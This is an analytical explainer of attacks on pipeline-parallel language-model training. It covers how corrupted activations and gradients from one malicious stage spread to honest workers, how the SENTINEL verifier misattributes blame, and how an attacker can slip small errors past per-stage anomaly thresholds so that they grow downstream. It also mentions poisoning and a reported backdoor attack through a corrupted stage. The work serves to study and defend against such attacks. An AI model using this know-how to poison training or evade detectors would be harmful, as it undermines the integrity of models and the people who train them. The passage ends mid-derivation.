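# How one corrupted stage makes honest machines look guilty in pipeline-parallel training

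## Training a model that is split across machines

Pipeline-parallel training splits a neural network that is too large for one machine's memory across several machines. The network computes in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. The operator divides the layers into consecutive groups, called stages, and assigns each stage to a different machine. Each machine after the first must wait for the previous machine's output before it can process a piece of data.

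This dependence causes trouble when one machine sends wrong numbers, whether because of an attack or a fault. The honest machines after it compute correctly on bad input, so their output looks abnormal too, and a detector that examines only outputs will wrongly flag them.

Inside a data centre, the operator owns every machine and worries mostly about hardware failures. When strangers contribute machines over the internet, malice becomes a practical concern too. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) warned of this early in *Position*, where they presented a poisoning attack that a malicious stage can easily carry out on such training. The most direct study of the false accusations is *SENTINEL*, by Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026). They call the spread of corruption to honest machines the "cascading effect" and built a detector meant to cope with it. They work at Pluralis Research, a laboratory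 that also runs this kind of training.

### One mini-batch, forward and back

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. In each round the network processes a small sample of the data, called a mini-batch, and a loss function measures how far its predictions were from the right answers. The operator uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight to decide which way to move that weight.

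When a model is cut into four stages, each worker is a machine that computes one stage for one share of the data. The four workers that process a given mini-batch form a pipe. In the forward pass, worker 1 receives the data *x* and computes *h*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), where *f*₁ is all the layers of stage 1. The result *h*₁ is an activation, which is the vector of numbers that a stage outputs and sends on. Worker 2 receives *h*₁, computes *h*₂ = *f*₂(*h*₁) and sends it to worker 3, which computes *h*₃ = *f*₃(*h*₂) and sends it to worker 4. Worker 4 turns *h*₃ into a prediction and computes the loss.

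The backward pass runs in the opposite direction. Worker 4 computes the derivative of the loss with respect to its own weights, called the parameter gradient, and keeps it to update those weights. It also computes the derivative of the loss with respect to *h*₃, the activation it received, called the activation gradient. Worker 4 sends the activation gradient back to worker 3, which uses it to compute its own two derivatives by the chain rule. The process repeats until it reaches worker 1.

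The toy pipeline below uses small numbers to show what the stages send each other. Each stage multiplies its input by a single weight. The pipeline's input is 1, the correct output is 5, and the loss is half the squared error.

| Worker | Weight | Receives, forward | Sends, forward | Receives, backward | Parameter gradient (kept) | Sends, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 (the data) | 2 | 3 | 3 | nothing |
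| 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | nothing (predicts 6) | nothing (starts from the error, 1) | 3 | 2 |

Worker 3 gets its parameter gradient of 12 by multiplying the activation it received, 6, by the activation gradient that came back to it, 2. Both numbers came from other machines, so if either is wrong, Worker 3 can multiply correctly and still get a useless result. Checking its own arithmetic would not reveal the problem.

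In a real model, each of these numbers is a long vector. The language model in most of the SENTINEL experiments uses a vector of 1,024 numbers as the activation for each token (a word or piece of a word). "Downstream" means further along in the direction the signal is moving, so worker 3 is downstream of worker 2 in the forward pass, and worker 2 is downstream of worker 3 in the backward pass.

Pluralis' *Training Architecture* describes the same exchange in Agora, the laboratory's working system. A worker takes a micro-batch (a small slice of the data) from its queue, runs its layers forward and sends the activations to a worker in the next stage. The last stage computes the loss and immediately starts the backward pass. Each earlier worker then recomputes its forward pass from a stored copy of its input, computes its gradients and sends the activation gradient to the worker that sent it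 the input. Parameter gradients are never sent between stages.

### The grid of stages and replicas

Data parallelism is the older and simpler way to divide training across machines. It splits the batch, whereas pipeline parallelism splits the model by layer (Argonne National Laboratory, *pretraining llms*, 2026). Each data-parallel worker holds a complete copy of the model and processes different data. The workers then average their parameter gradients and apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. This method requires no change to the model, but it works only if the model fits on a single machine.

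Large training runs combine the two. Several workers hold the same stage and process different mini-batches; they are replicas of one another. With three replicas of each of four stages, the twelve workers form a grid:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe A, mini-batch A | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
| Pipe B, mini-batch B | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
| Pipe C, mini-batch C | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |

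Activations and activation gradients travel along the rows. Workers in the same column, such as A2, B2 and C2, hold the same weights, so they average their parameter gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues mostly used a grid of 16 stages with 8 replicas each, or 128 workers in all. Each pipe in this grid always consisted of the same workers. Unlike in the textbook setup, Agora's replicas each apply their own parameter gradients, and every five steps they average 5% of their weights to keep from drifting apart.

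Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes a grid of this kind made from volunteers' graphics cards, rented cloud machines and other hardware across the internet. Pluralis says it is currently conducting open training runs with many participants. The latest run it names is Pluralis-13B, of September 2026, which it lists among its previous runs. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the run before that, Pluralis-8B, 330 contributor nodes helped train an 8.6-billion-parameter model, split into seven stages, over 40 days.

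The node count alone doesn't show how much such a run depends on strangers. On 19 May 2026, during the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis listed 92% of the computing power on the run's dashboard as its own and 8% as contributors'. Outsiders could still join. According to Pluralis' *Requirements*, they needed a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, a fast connection, a machine in North America and a free account token that served only as identification.

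### Who may be dishonest

Dolatabadi and colleagues use a threat model in which any worker in the middle of the pipeline may be malicious and may send anything in place of the correct activation or activation gradient. Fewer than half of the replicas at each stage are malicious. The first and last stages are honest, because they handle the users' data and compute the loss. At first, they assume that attackers do not coordinate, but they relax this assumption in their experiments. All traffic between consecutive stages passes through trusted nodes called verifiers. Each verifier compares the signals with an average of past signals at that stage to find malicious workers and exclude them.

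Honest workers in the last stage can still be falsely accused, because they receive whatever the middle stages send. If another worker has corrupted that input, these honest workers are called contaminated workers.

The verifiers are the most demanding part of this arrangement. Dolatabadi and colleagues planned to run them on the "trainer" nodes of SWARM, an earlier system in which trainers carry each mini-batch from stage to stage along a randomly chosen route. The operator controls the trainers, and they are cheap, at about $0.15 an hour each on Amazon's cloud by the paper's estimate, compared with $1.21 for a worker. But in its September 2026 run, Pluralis tested a new architecture in which workers pass activations directly to one another, without a trainer in between. A verifier like SENTINEL's would have to be put back into that path or do its checks elsewhere. In May 2026, Pluralis'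 *Overview* still listed defence against disruptive participants as future work, "not yet implemented".

The attackers in this threat model want to stop training or spoil its result. In April 2026, Gensyn researchers reported in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that a single corrupted stage can also change how the finished model behaves.

### Why the older defences look in the wrong place

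Researchers had already studied malicious machines in data-parallel training for years. They call a machine Byzantine if it may send anything, and they designed rules for combining parameter gradients when some come from Byzantine machines. Krum, from 2017, keeps the one submitted gradient that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. Bulyan, from 2018, repeats a selection like Krum's, then averages the selected gradients coordinate by coordinate, leaving out extreme values.

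These rules work on the columns of the grid. The replicas of stage 2 all estimate the same average gradient, so a robust average of their answers is a sensible replacement for any one of them. The rules do not work for the activations passed along a row. Worker B3 needs the activation for mini-batch B, because worker B4 could not compute the loss on B from an average over mini-batches A, B and C. Averaged activations are still useful as a standard of comparison, and the verifiers designed by Dolatabadi and colleagues use them this way, so their claim that activations from different workers cannot be aggregated at all is too strong.

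Krum might still discard the unusual parameter gradient of an honest worker that received a corrupted activation. By then the corrupted activation has moved on to the next stage, and discarding the gradient does not identify the worker that corrupted it. Krum and Bulyan also need most of the submitted gradients to be sound, which an honest majority at each stage does not guarantee. Suppose a quarter of the workers at each untrusted stage are malicious and their positions are independent. With two such stages, (3/4)², or 56%, of the pipes contain only honest workers. With ten, (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%, do. If all those attackers corrupt their activations at once, nearly every pipe produces bad parameter gradients, although three quarters of the workers are honest.

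Dolatabadi and colleagues tested their detector against a mixture of attacks, both alone and combined with either Krum or Bulyan. The model's final validation loss (its average error on text held back from training) was 3.83 with the detector alone, 3.87 with Krum added and 3.88 with Bulyan added, so the defences can operate together. They didn't test Krum or Bulyan without the detector, so the claim that those two defences are insufficient depends on the argument about rows and columns, which I think holds.

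### The simulated corruptions

The SENTINEL experiments use seven kinds of corruption. In the table, *x* is the activation or activation gradient that an honest worker would have sent. The last two columns show the final validation loss with no detector, for attacks on activations and on activation gradients respectively. Without any attack, the loss was 3.82.

| Corruption | What the worker sends | Loss, activations | Loss, activation gradients |
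|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same value everywhere, here zeros | 11.76 | 3.94 |
| Random | Fresh draws from a standard normal distribution | 7.78 | 9.60 |
| Scaled | α*x*, here with α = −1 | 4.11 | 3.89 |
| Sign-flipped | *x* with each entry's sign reversed at random, here with probability 10% | 4.62 | 3.99 |
| Noisy | *x* plus normally distributed noise | 3.89 | 10.81 |
| Delayed | The worker's own *x* from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 10.16 |
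| Statistically matched noise | Noise built from the mean and spread of *x*, here at the 99% setting | 7.68 | 4.18 |

These runs lasted 5,000 steps on a model of 0.6 billion parameters. A quarter of the workers at each attacked stage were malicious, and a quarter of those were active at a time. The worst figure, 11.76, is about what a model would score if it had learned nothing usable and gave each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary the same probability. Added noise did little harm when applied to activations but wrecked training when applied to activation gradients, while matched noise had the opposite pattern. A detector therefore has to check both activations and activation gradients.

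### Counting right and wrong accusations

Precision is the share of accused workers that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious workers that the detector accuses. Dolatabadi and colleagues also report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose 24 of 128 workers are malicious and a detector accuses 27, including all 24. Recall is 100% and precision is 24/27, or 89%. The false-positive rate, the share of honest workers accused, is 3/104, or 2.9%.

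Precision depends heavily on the number of attackers. It drops to 50% if there are 3 malicious workers instead of 24 and the same three honest workers are wrongly flagged, while the false-positive rate barely changes. In most of the SENTINEL experiments, 25% or 37.5% of the workers at a stage are malicious, so their precision figures would not apply to a run with only a few attackers.

SENTINEL's algorithm uses a different false-positive rate, measured per signal. A verifier flags a worker when it finds one of the worker's signals anomalous, and repeated or extreme flags lead to a ban. The algorithm adjusts its thresholds to keep the share of honest signals outside the accepted range below a target such as 1%. At 1%, an honest worker that sends one activation per step would collect about 40 flags in 4,000 steps, so a low rate per signal does not by itself keep honest workers from being banned.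 The algorithm also calculates this rate only from signals that the verifier has already accepted as clean. This excludes abnormal signals from contaminated workers, so the algorithm can meet its target while the verifier is flagging honest workers downstream of an attacker.

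## How a corrupted signal travels from stage to stage

Lu and colleagues point out that in a single pipe, a worker that receives a vector of zeros from the previous worker has nothing to compare it with and can only process it and pass on the result. The corruption then spreads in four ways. It moves forward to later stages and comes back through the loss to every stage of the pipe. Averaging the parameter gradients carries it into the weights of all replicas. It can also enter the average of past signals that a detector uses for comparison.

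### Forward to later stages

Suppose the worker at stage *s* should send the activation *h* but sends *h* + δ, where δ is the corruption. If δ is small, the next stage computes

*f*(*h* + δ) ≈ *f*(*h*) + *J*δ

where *J* is the stage's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output number with respect to each input number. The next stage's output is therefore wrong by about *J*δ. The stage after that multiplies this error by its own Jacobian, and so on, so that *k* stages later

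error ≈ *J*ₛ₊ₖ ⋯ *J*ₛ₊₂ *J*ₛ₊₁ δ

The gain of a stage is the largest factor by which its Jacobian can lengthen a vector. The error after *k* stages is at most the length of δ times the product of the *k* gains. Over eleven stages, the error can grow to 2.9 times its original size if every gain is 1.1, and at most 31% of it is left if every gain is 0.9. The actual error is usually smaller than this bound, because the direction one stage stretches most is rarely the direction the next stage stretches most.

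The approximation fails for large corruptions, such as replacing the whole activation with random numbers. The ceiling still holds if each gain is the stage's largest anywhere between the correct and corrupted inputs.

In the toy pipeline from the previous section, the stages multiply by 2, 3, 0.5 and 2. Suppose worker 2 sends 7 instead of 6. Worker 3 halves the error and sends 3.5 instead of 3. Worker 4 doubles the error and predicts 7 instead of 6.

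Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that errors can grow along the pipeline and cross a detection threshold only several stages after the attacker, so that the first worker flagged is honest. They also expect attackers in early stages to do more damage, because their errors pass through more stages. Both claims are plausible, but they depend on gains being mostly above 1. With gains below 1, an error from an early stage would arrive smaller than one from a late stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues did not measure the gains in their models.

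### What residual connections and normalisation do to the error

The gains depend on how the layers are built. A layer in a transformer, the usual design for language models, has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Each part adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

output = *h* + *F*(norm(*h*))

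The bare *h* in this formula is the residual connection. It carries a corruption δ through the layer unchanged, and *F* adds whatever change δ causes in its output. The error therefore persists unless that change cancels it, and grows if the change points in the same direction. Each layer also adds its normal output, which usually increases the activation's norm with depth, so an error of constant size may still become a smaller share of the signal.

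The normalisation step, norm(*h*), divides the vector by its root-mean-square size before *F* receives it, which removes some errors from *F*'s input. If an attacker doubles the activation, for example, *F*'s input does not change. If the attacker reverses its sign, *F* receives a reversed input, because the division changes only the vector's length. If the attacker adds a corruption much larger than the honest activation, *F* receives a vector of normal size that contains almost none of the honest signal. In all these cases, the residual connection carries the corrupted vector onward without normalising it.

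An activation of all zeros is a special case in Llama 3, the model design in most of the SENTINEL experiments. Its layers have no constant terms, so the zeros stay zeros through every later stage. The last stage then gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which produces the 11.76 loss of uniform guessing on a corrupted mini-batch. Dolatabadi and colleagues found the same loss on validation text from all three of their text collections, so the damaged models were probably making uniform predictions there too.

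*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how errors travel through transformer layers. The researchers imitated hardware faults in two small language models, of 135 and 124 million parameters, by flipping four random bits in each of 100,000 randomly chosen numbers in one component's output. They measured the error at later components as a fraction of the length of the fault-free output.

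Errors shrank sharply when they occurred in the queries and keys, the vectors that attention uses to calculate how much each token should draw on the others. The calculation ends in a softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1. Both the softmax and the residual addition after it damped the errors. Errors in most other components, including the feed-forward network, reached the next residual addition without being normalised and still showed up there as an abnormal change in size.

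A pipeline worker normally sends its neighbour the output of its last residual addition. An attacker who corrupts this vector introduces an error at the point where errors persisted in these tests, and the softmax in the next stage can damp only the part of the error that passes through the queries and keys. The tests are a rough guide to such attacks, because a hardware fault flips bits in one component, while an attacker can replace a whole activation.

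### Back through the loss

If a corrupted activation changes the last worker's prediction, every activation gradient computed from that prediction is wrong, including those sent to workers before the attacker, even though those workers handled only clean data in the forward pass.

The table gives the parameter gradients in the toy pipeline for two attacks by worker 2. In the first, it sends an activation of 7 instead of 6. In the second, it sends the correct activation but then sends worker 1 an activation gradient of 4 instead of 3.

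| Worker | No attack | Corrupted activation | Corrupted activation gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 28 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

The corrupted activation was only a sixth too large, yet every parameter gradient at least doubled. The honest prediction, 6, was only 1 above the right answer, 5, so raising it to 7 doubled the error that the backward pass starts from. The gradients on workers 3 and 4 more than doubled, because each worker multiplies the activation it received by the activation gradient that comes back, and both were too large.

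The backward pass uses the transposes of the forward pass's Jacobians, and transposing a matrix doesn't change its gain. The gains of the later stages therefore apply twice to an error from a corrupted activation, once on the way to the loss and again on the way back. With eleven later stages at a gain of 1.1, each pass can multiply the error by about 2.9, for a total of about 8. Real layers add a further error because they calculate their Jacobians at the wrong activations. The toy stages avoid this because their weights are constant multipliers.

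The loss function limits how much a corrupted signal can enlarge the gradient that starts the backward pass. Language models normally train on the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient with respect to the model's output scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. For any one prediction, this gradient has length at most √2, however wrong the prediction is.

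A corrupted activation gradient avoids this limit, because the attacker inserts it after the loss. If the attacker sends *g* + η instead of *g*, the error η travels back through each earlier stage to stage 1. Its size changes along the way by the same rule as in the forward direction. Later stages are unaffected during that pass, because they have already finished their forward and backward work on the mini-batch. In the table, only worker 1 has a wrong parameter gradient.

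### Into the weights of all replicas

The corruption stays inside one pipe until the replicas of each stage average their parameter gradients. Suppose stage 3 of the toy pipeline has eight replicas. Seven compute a parameter gradient of 12, and the contaminated one computes 28. The average is 14, and all eight replicas apply it to their weights.

Averaging over eight replicas cuts the error to an eighth of its size. This helps much more against small errors than large ones, because a parameter gradient 1,000 times too large still makes the average about 125 times too large. Dolatabadi and colleagues combine this averaging with the product of gains in their bound on how far undetected attackers can move the parameter gradients.

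A corrupted activation gradient eventually affects later stages as well. It changes the weights of the earlier stages in every pipe, even those without an attacker, and from the next forward pass on, those stages send slightly different activations to all the stages after them.

Agora's replicas average only a small part of their weights at a time, so the contaminated replica would absorb the whole error at first and pass it on to the others gradually.

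The size of an error in the signals passed between stages is a poor guide to the damage it does to the weights. When Xia and colleagues injected faults into the queries and keys, the errors were hard to see downstream and barely changed the loss at the time, but they led to some of the largest differences in loss at the end of training. Faults in the values and the feed-forward network caused bigger jumps in the loss, which faded as clean updates followed. These experiments simulated accidental faults in 1% of training steps, but an attacker could deliberately choose errors that are hard to detect and still change the model.

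### Into the detector's reference average

The average that the SENTINEL verifiers use is an exponential moving average, which gives recent signals more weight than old ones. At each step, a verifier computes

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × mean of the replicas' signals

with β = 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for activation gradients. Corrupted signals that the verifier accepts become part of the average. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a limit on how far this can go. If a fraction γ of the replicas each shift their signal by at most ε, the average moves by at most (1 − β)γε in one step and never by more than γε in total.

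With two attackers among eight replicas, γ is 0.25. The average of activations can move by 2.5% of ε in the first step and by 25% of ε if the attack continues. If the attackers always push in the same direction, about half of the 25% shift builds up within seven steps. The corrupted signals are then closer to the average than they should be, and honest signals can be further from it.

The verifiers leave flagged signals out of the average, so this happens only with corruption they miss. The proof counts only the malicious workers at the stage itself, but a contaminated worker's output enters the average in the same way. One undetected attacker at stage 5 of a fixed pipe can therefore shift the averages at all later stages. If different pipes have attackers at different stages, most signals at a late stage may be corrupt even though most workers there are honest. The formula's γ has to include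 all the corrupt signals.

### How far an attacker at stage 5 of 16 reaches

Take a grid of 16 stages with 8 replicas each, and one attacker at stage 5 that corrupts one mini-batch.

| What the corruption reaches | Corrupted activation | Corrupted activation gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Later stages in the forward pass | 11 (stages 6 to 16) | None |
| Stages with wrong parameter gradients in that pipe | All 16 | 4 (stages 1 to 4) |
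| Workers whose weights are off after the next averaged update | Up to 128 | Up to 32 |

If the attacker is at stage *s* of *p*, a corrupted activation can reach the *p* − *s* later stages in the forward pass and then every stage, including the attacker's own, in the backward pass. In a 16-stage pipeline, 15 other workers would then receive something wrong. A corrupted activation gradient can reach only the *s* − 1 earlier stages. In either case, an error that shrinks at every stage may be too small to matter by the end.

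The reach of a corrupted activation gradient depends heavily on the attacker's position. An attacker at stage 2 can corrupt only stage 1 this way, while one at stage 14 can corrupt 13 stages. Dolatabadi and colleagues kept the first stage and the last two honest in their main experiments, which left stages 2 to 14 open to attack. Averaged over those 13 positions, a corrupted activation reaches 8 later stages on the forward pass, and a corrupted activation gradient reaches 7 earlier stages on the backward pass. These averages are close, so nearly all of the difference in reach arises because a corrupted activation also changes the loss, and the corruption then travels back through the stages in the gradients.

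### Which kind of corruption does more damage

Dolatabadi and colleagues give two reasons why corrupting activations often does more damage than corrupting activation gradients. Corrupted activations reach further, and because activations are orders of magnitude larger than activation gradients, an attacker who alters them can introduce larger errors.

Their results support this only in part. They tried twelve corruptions of each kind of signal on one text collection with no detector running, and corrupting the activation led to the higher final loss in eight cases. In the other four, which were a vector of ones, random values, added noise and delayed signals, corrupting the activation gradient was much worse. The vector of ones, for example, gave a final loss of 10.63 when sent as an activation gradient and 7.78 when sent as an activation. Only zeroed activations did more damage than these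 four gradient attacks.

Gradient attacks from the same position reach the same stages, yet some wreck training and others barely affect it. The size of the error relative to the honest signal explains more of this difference than reach does. Reversing the signs in a tiny activation gradient produces only a tiny error, whereas a vector of ones is a thousand times too large if the honest values are around 0.001. The vector of ones also enters after the loss, so the limit on the loss derivative does not apply to it.

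The time it took to ban the attackers fits this account. SENTINEL bans a worker immediately if its signal exceeds about 100 times the threshold. When workers replaced activation gradients with ones or random values, or added noise to them, the verifiers banned them after one step on average. The same three corruptions took 6 to 15 steps to catch in activations. Xia and colleagues found that gradients have a related weakness to hardware faults. Small gradients have more zeros among the bits that store a number's scale, and flipping one of those zeros to 1 makes the number larger, sometimes enormously.

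Delayed activation gradients are harder to explain. They should be roughly as large as honest ones, since the same worker computed them 100 steps earlier, yet they drove the loss to 10.16. With noise matched to the honest gradient's mean and spread, the loss reached only about 4.2. Neither the size of the corrupted gradients nor how far the corruption travels explains the difference.

Lu and colleagues ran a separate comparison with one attacker in a single pipe of six machines. The attacker either reversed the sign of the activations or replaced the activation gradients with random noise. The table gives the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) at an attack rate of 0.7.

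| Model | Text | No attack | Activations attacked | Activation gradients attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | WikiText | 29.8 | 52.4 | 2,128 |
| OPT-350M | arXiv abstracts | 22.6 | 1,384 | 1,384 |
| OPT-350M | OpenWebText | 41.4 | 3,578 | 3,584 |
| GPT2-1.5B | WikiText | 40.1 | 2,504 | 788 |
| GPT2-1.5B | arXiv abstracts | 35.3 | 843 | 275 |
| GPT2-1.5B | OpenWebText | 53.4 | 3,226 | 2,065 |

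On the smaller model, attacking the activation gradients was at least as harmful as attacking the activations. On the larger model, it was less harmful for all three texts. The two attacks differ in type as well as direction, so the table cannot isolate the effect of how far the corruption spreads. The baseline is also unreliable, because at an attack rate of 0.3 several attacked models ended with lower perplexity than the clean one. Lu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting in the clean runs.

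The ordering on the larger model also differs from the SENTINEL results, where reversing the sign of activations raised the loss only to 4.11 and random activation gradients raised it to 9.60. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained language models, with no replicas to dilute the errors and an attacker that was active most of the time. Which signal is more dangerous to corrupt seems to depend on the model and the training set-up as well as the direction of the attack.

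## Why honest workers fail the test

A SENTINEL verifier judges each signal by its distance from the average of past signals at that stage. The verifier doesn't account for what the sender received, so an honest worker can fail because of another worker's error.

### How a verifier tests a signal

Only honest workers take part in the first 1,000 training steps, while the verifier builds its reference average. After that, the verifier compares each new signal with the average from just before that signal arrived.

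Honest workers process different text, so their signals always differ somewhat from the average. The weight β that the average gives to older signals smooths out much of this variation. In a run where attackers sent delayed activations, Dolatabadi and colleagues set β to 0, so the verifiers compared signals only with the latest average. The verifiers still caught every attacker, but precision was 23%, which fits a run in which they accused 104 workers and only 24 were malicious. With the usual settings, the paper gives the precision for this attack as 100% in one place and 89% in another.

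The verifier calculates four distances between the new signal *h* and the reference average *m*:

- The mean absolute difference is the average of |*h*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ| over all the numbers in the signal.
- The normalised Euclidean distance first rescales each vector to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then averages the squared differences.
- The sign-flip ratio is the share of positions where *h* and *m* have different signs.
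- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both signals onto a random direction, which turns each into a list of numbers. It sorts the two lists and averages the gaps between them, then repeats this for other directions.

The next table shows why one distance is not enough. The reference average is (4, −2, 1, −3). The Wasserstein column is computed as if these four numbers were the list obtained from one direction.

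| Signal sent | Mean absolute difference | Normalised Euclidean | Sign-flip ratio | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled: (8, −4, 2, −6) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Reversed: (−4, 2, −1, 3) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Reordered: (1, −3, 4, −2) | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the signal does not change the normalised Euclidean distance, because the rescaling cancels the doubling. The Wasserstein distance compares sorted values, so it stays the same when the numbers are reordered.

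Each distance has its own threshold, which the verifier sets from the distances of signals it accepted over the past 100 steps. It finds their median *q*₂ and their quartiles *q*₁ and *q*₃, which mark off the middle half of the distances. It flags a signal at distance Γ if

|Γ − *q*₂| ≥ *k*(*q*₃ − *q*₁)

If the quartiles are 0.9 and 1.1, the median is 1.0 and *k* is 1.5, the verifier accepts distances between 0.7 and 1.3. A signal can therefore also fail for being too close to the average, which could expose a worker that returns a copy of the average instead of doing its job.

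The value 1.5 comes from a rule by the statistician John Tukey, who measured from the quartiles. SENTINEL measures from the median, which makes the accepted range narrower. If the distances followed a normal distribution, Tukey's rule would flag 0.7% of clean signals and SENTINEL's would flag 4.3%. The verifier corrects for this by adjusting *k* until the share of past accepted distances outside the range is close to a target.

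In the main experiments, the target share of distances outside the range was 0.01% for activations and 0.1% for activation gradients. Eight workers produce at most 800 distances in 100 steps, so a single distance outside the range is at least 0.125% of the sample. The sample is too small for the verifier to measure either target rate.

A worker fails if its signal exceeds the threshold for any one of the four distances, which raises the false-positive rate even when every input is clean. If each distance flags 1% of clean signals, the four together flag up to 4%, or 3.9% if they are independent. Pearson and Chandra Sekar (1936), in *The Efficiency of Statistical Tools*, warned about judging data by whichever of several criteria looks worst. They pointed out that the relevant probability is the chance that the worst of all the criteria would be so extreme.

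### The right output for the wrong input

The verifier has a more serious fault, which even perfect thresholds would not fix. It checks whether an output is unusual for the stage, but it should check whether the output is correct for the input the worker received.

In the toy pipeline, an honest worker 3 sends 3.5 instead of 3 when worker 2 sends it 7 instead of 6. A malicious worker 3 could also receive the correct 6 and send 3.5. The verifier compares 3.5 with an average near 3 in both cases, so it gets the same four distances and must reach the same verdict. No distance or threshold can distinguish the two workers if the test uses only the output, so the verifier would have to check the output against the input.

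*The identification of multiple outliers* (Davies and Gather, 1993) defines an outlier by where it lies relative to a model of the good observations, without assuming that it comes from a different source. By that definition, the contaminated worker's 3.5 is an outlier, and the verifier is right to flag the value. Its mistake is to treat an abnormal signal as evidence that the sender is malicious.

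### How contaminated inputs raise the false-positive rate

Let *q* be the share of honest workers' signals that were computed from corrupted inputs. Let *a* be the rate at which the verifier flags honest signals computed from clean inputs, counting all four distances together, and let *b* be the rate for those computed from corrupted inputs. The share of all honest signals that the verifier flags is then

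false-positive rate = (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*

Suppose the verifier flags 1% of honest signals when the inputs are clean (*a*) and 90% when they are corrupted (*b*), and 25% of honest workers' inputs are corrupted (*q*). It then flags 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 90%, or 23.25%, of honest signals. If a quarter of the workers at the stage are malicious and the verifier flags all of their signals, only 59% of its flags fall on malicious workers, compared with 97% if every honest input were clean.

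The next table, also an illustration, keeps *a* at 1% and varies the other two quantities.

| Honest signals with corrupted input (*q*) | Share of those flagged (*b*) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 1% |
| 5% | 90% | 5.45% |
| 25% | 10% | 3.25% |
| 25% | 90% | 23.25% |
| 61% | 90% | 55.3% |

Better calibration on clean signals barely helps. Cutting *a* from 1% to 0.01% lowers the 23.25% only to 22.5%, because nearly all wrong flags come from contaminated workers. Wider thresholds would reduce *b*, but they would also miss more attackers. The remaining options are to reduce *q* by catching attackers before their output reaches other workers, and to stop counting flags on mini-batches already known to be corrupted. SENTINEL's verifiers do this with taint marks, labels that show other verifiers that a mini-batch is already corrupted, so that they don't hold its anomalies against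 workers downstream.

The flags are also unevenly distributed, because in fixed pipes the same honest workers receive the corrupted input every time. SENTINEL bans a worker after five flags and removes one flag after 100 consecutive clean steps. In the illustration, an honest worker behind a persistent attacker would collect five flags in about six steps if no taint mark protected it, while one in a clean pipe would collect only about one flag every 100 steps. Many of the attackers in the experiments lasted about six steps.

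Dolatabadi and colleagues did not measure *q* or *b*, but one of their experiments gives indirect evidence that contamination matters more than the error rate on clean inputs. They tested the detector on a mixture of attacks with one distance at a time and compared the results with those for all four together. The table's counts of accused honest workers are calculated from the published precision and recall.

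| Distance used | Precision | Recall | Honest workers accused | Final validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-flip ratio | 42.9% | 83.3% | 40 | 8.88 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 40.0% | 94.4% | 51 | 6.33 |
| Normalised Euclidean | 75.0% | 75.0% | 9 | 10.27 |
| Mean absolute difference | 71.1% | 88.9% | 13 | 3.88 |
| All four | 83.7% | 92.3% | 7 | 3.83 |

The test that uses all four distances flagged the fewest honest workers, even though, with the same signals and thresholds, it flags everything that any one distance would flag. It probably caught damaging attackers before they could contaminate others. In the formula, using four distances raised *a* but lowered *q* by more than enough to compensate.

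The experiment can't establish why honest workers were accused. Missed attackers also damage the shared weights and the reference average, and both could lead to false accusations. The run that used only the normalised Euclidean distance had the worst loss, but only nine honest workers were accused in it, so more damage to training does not always mean more false accusations. The single-distance runs also appear to have had 36 malicious workers, and the combined run 39.

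### When the first flag falls on an honest worker

The examples so far assume that the verifier also flags the attacker. An attacker can avoid being flagged by sending an error small enough to pass the test and relying on later stages to enlarge it.

Suppose the attacker is at stage 5 and introduces an error of 0.01. The error grows by a factor of 1.5 at each later stage, and every verifier flags errors above 0.05. These numbers are invented for illustration.

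| Stage | Worker | Error | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Malicious | 0.0100 | No |
| 6 | Honest | 0.0150 | No |
| 7 | Honest | 0.0225 | No |
| 8 | Honest | 0.0338 | No |
| 9 | Honest | 0.0506 | Yes |

The verifiers first flag the worker at stage 9, four stages after the attacker. If they ban that worker, the attacker remains, and any honest worker that takes over stage 9 in the same pipe will receive the same corrupted input. A taint mark added at stage 9 would protect only the workers at later stages.

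An error that starts at ε and grows by a factor of *g* at each stage reaches the threshold τ after a delay of ln(τ/ε)/ln *g* stages, rounded up. Halving the starting error to 0.005 would extend this delay from four stages to six. With a growth factor of 1.1, an error of 0.01 would need 17 stages to reach the threshold, so it would not trigger a flag in a 16-stage pipeline. The delayed flag is therefore a danger only when errors grow fairly quickly from stage to stage.

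The example also uses the same threshold at every stage, whereas each SENTINEL verifier calibrates its own. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds for stages whose errors grow most in later stages, but leave this for future work. In the example, the verifier at stage 5 would need a threshold below 0.01 to catch the attacker first. That would work only if clean signals from honest workers at stage 5 rarely varied by that much.

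### An honest majority can still have mostly corrupted inputs

Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a condition under which random assignment of workers to stages is likely to give every stage the honest majority that SENTINEL needs. With *p* stages, *d* replicas of each and *b* malicious workers in total, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if

*b* ≤ *dp*/2 − *p*√((*d*/2) ln(*p*/ε))

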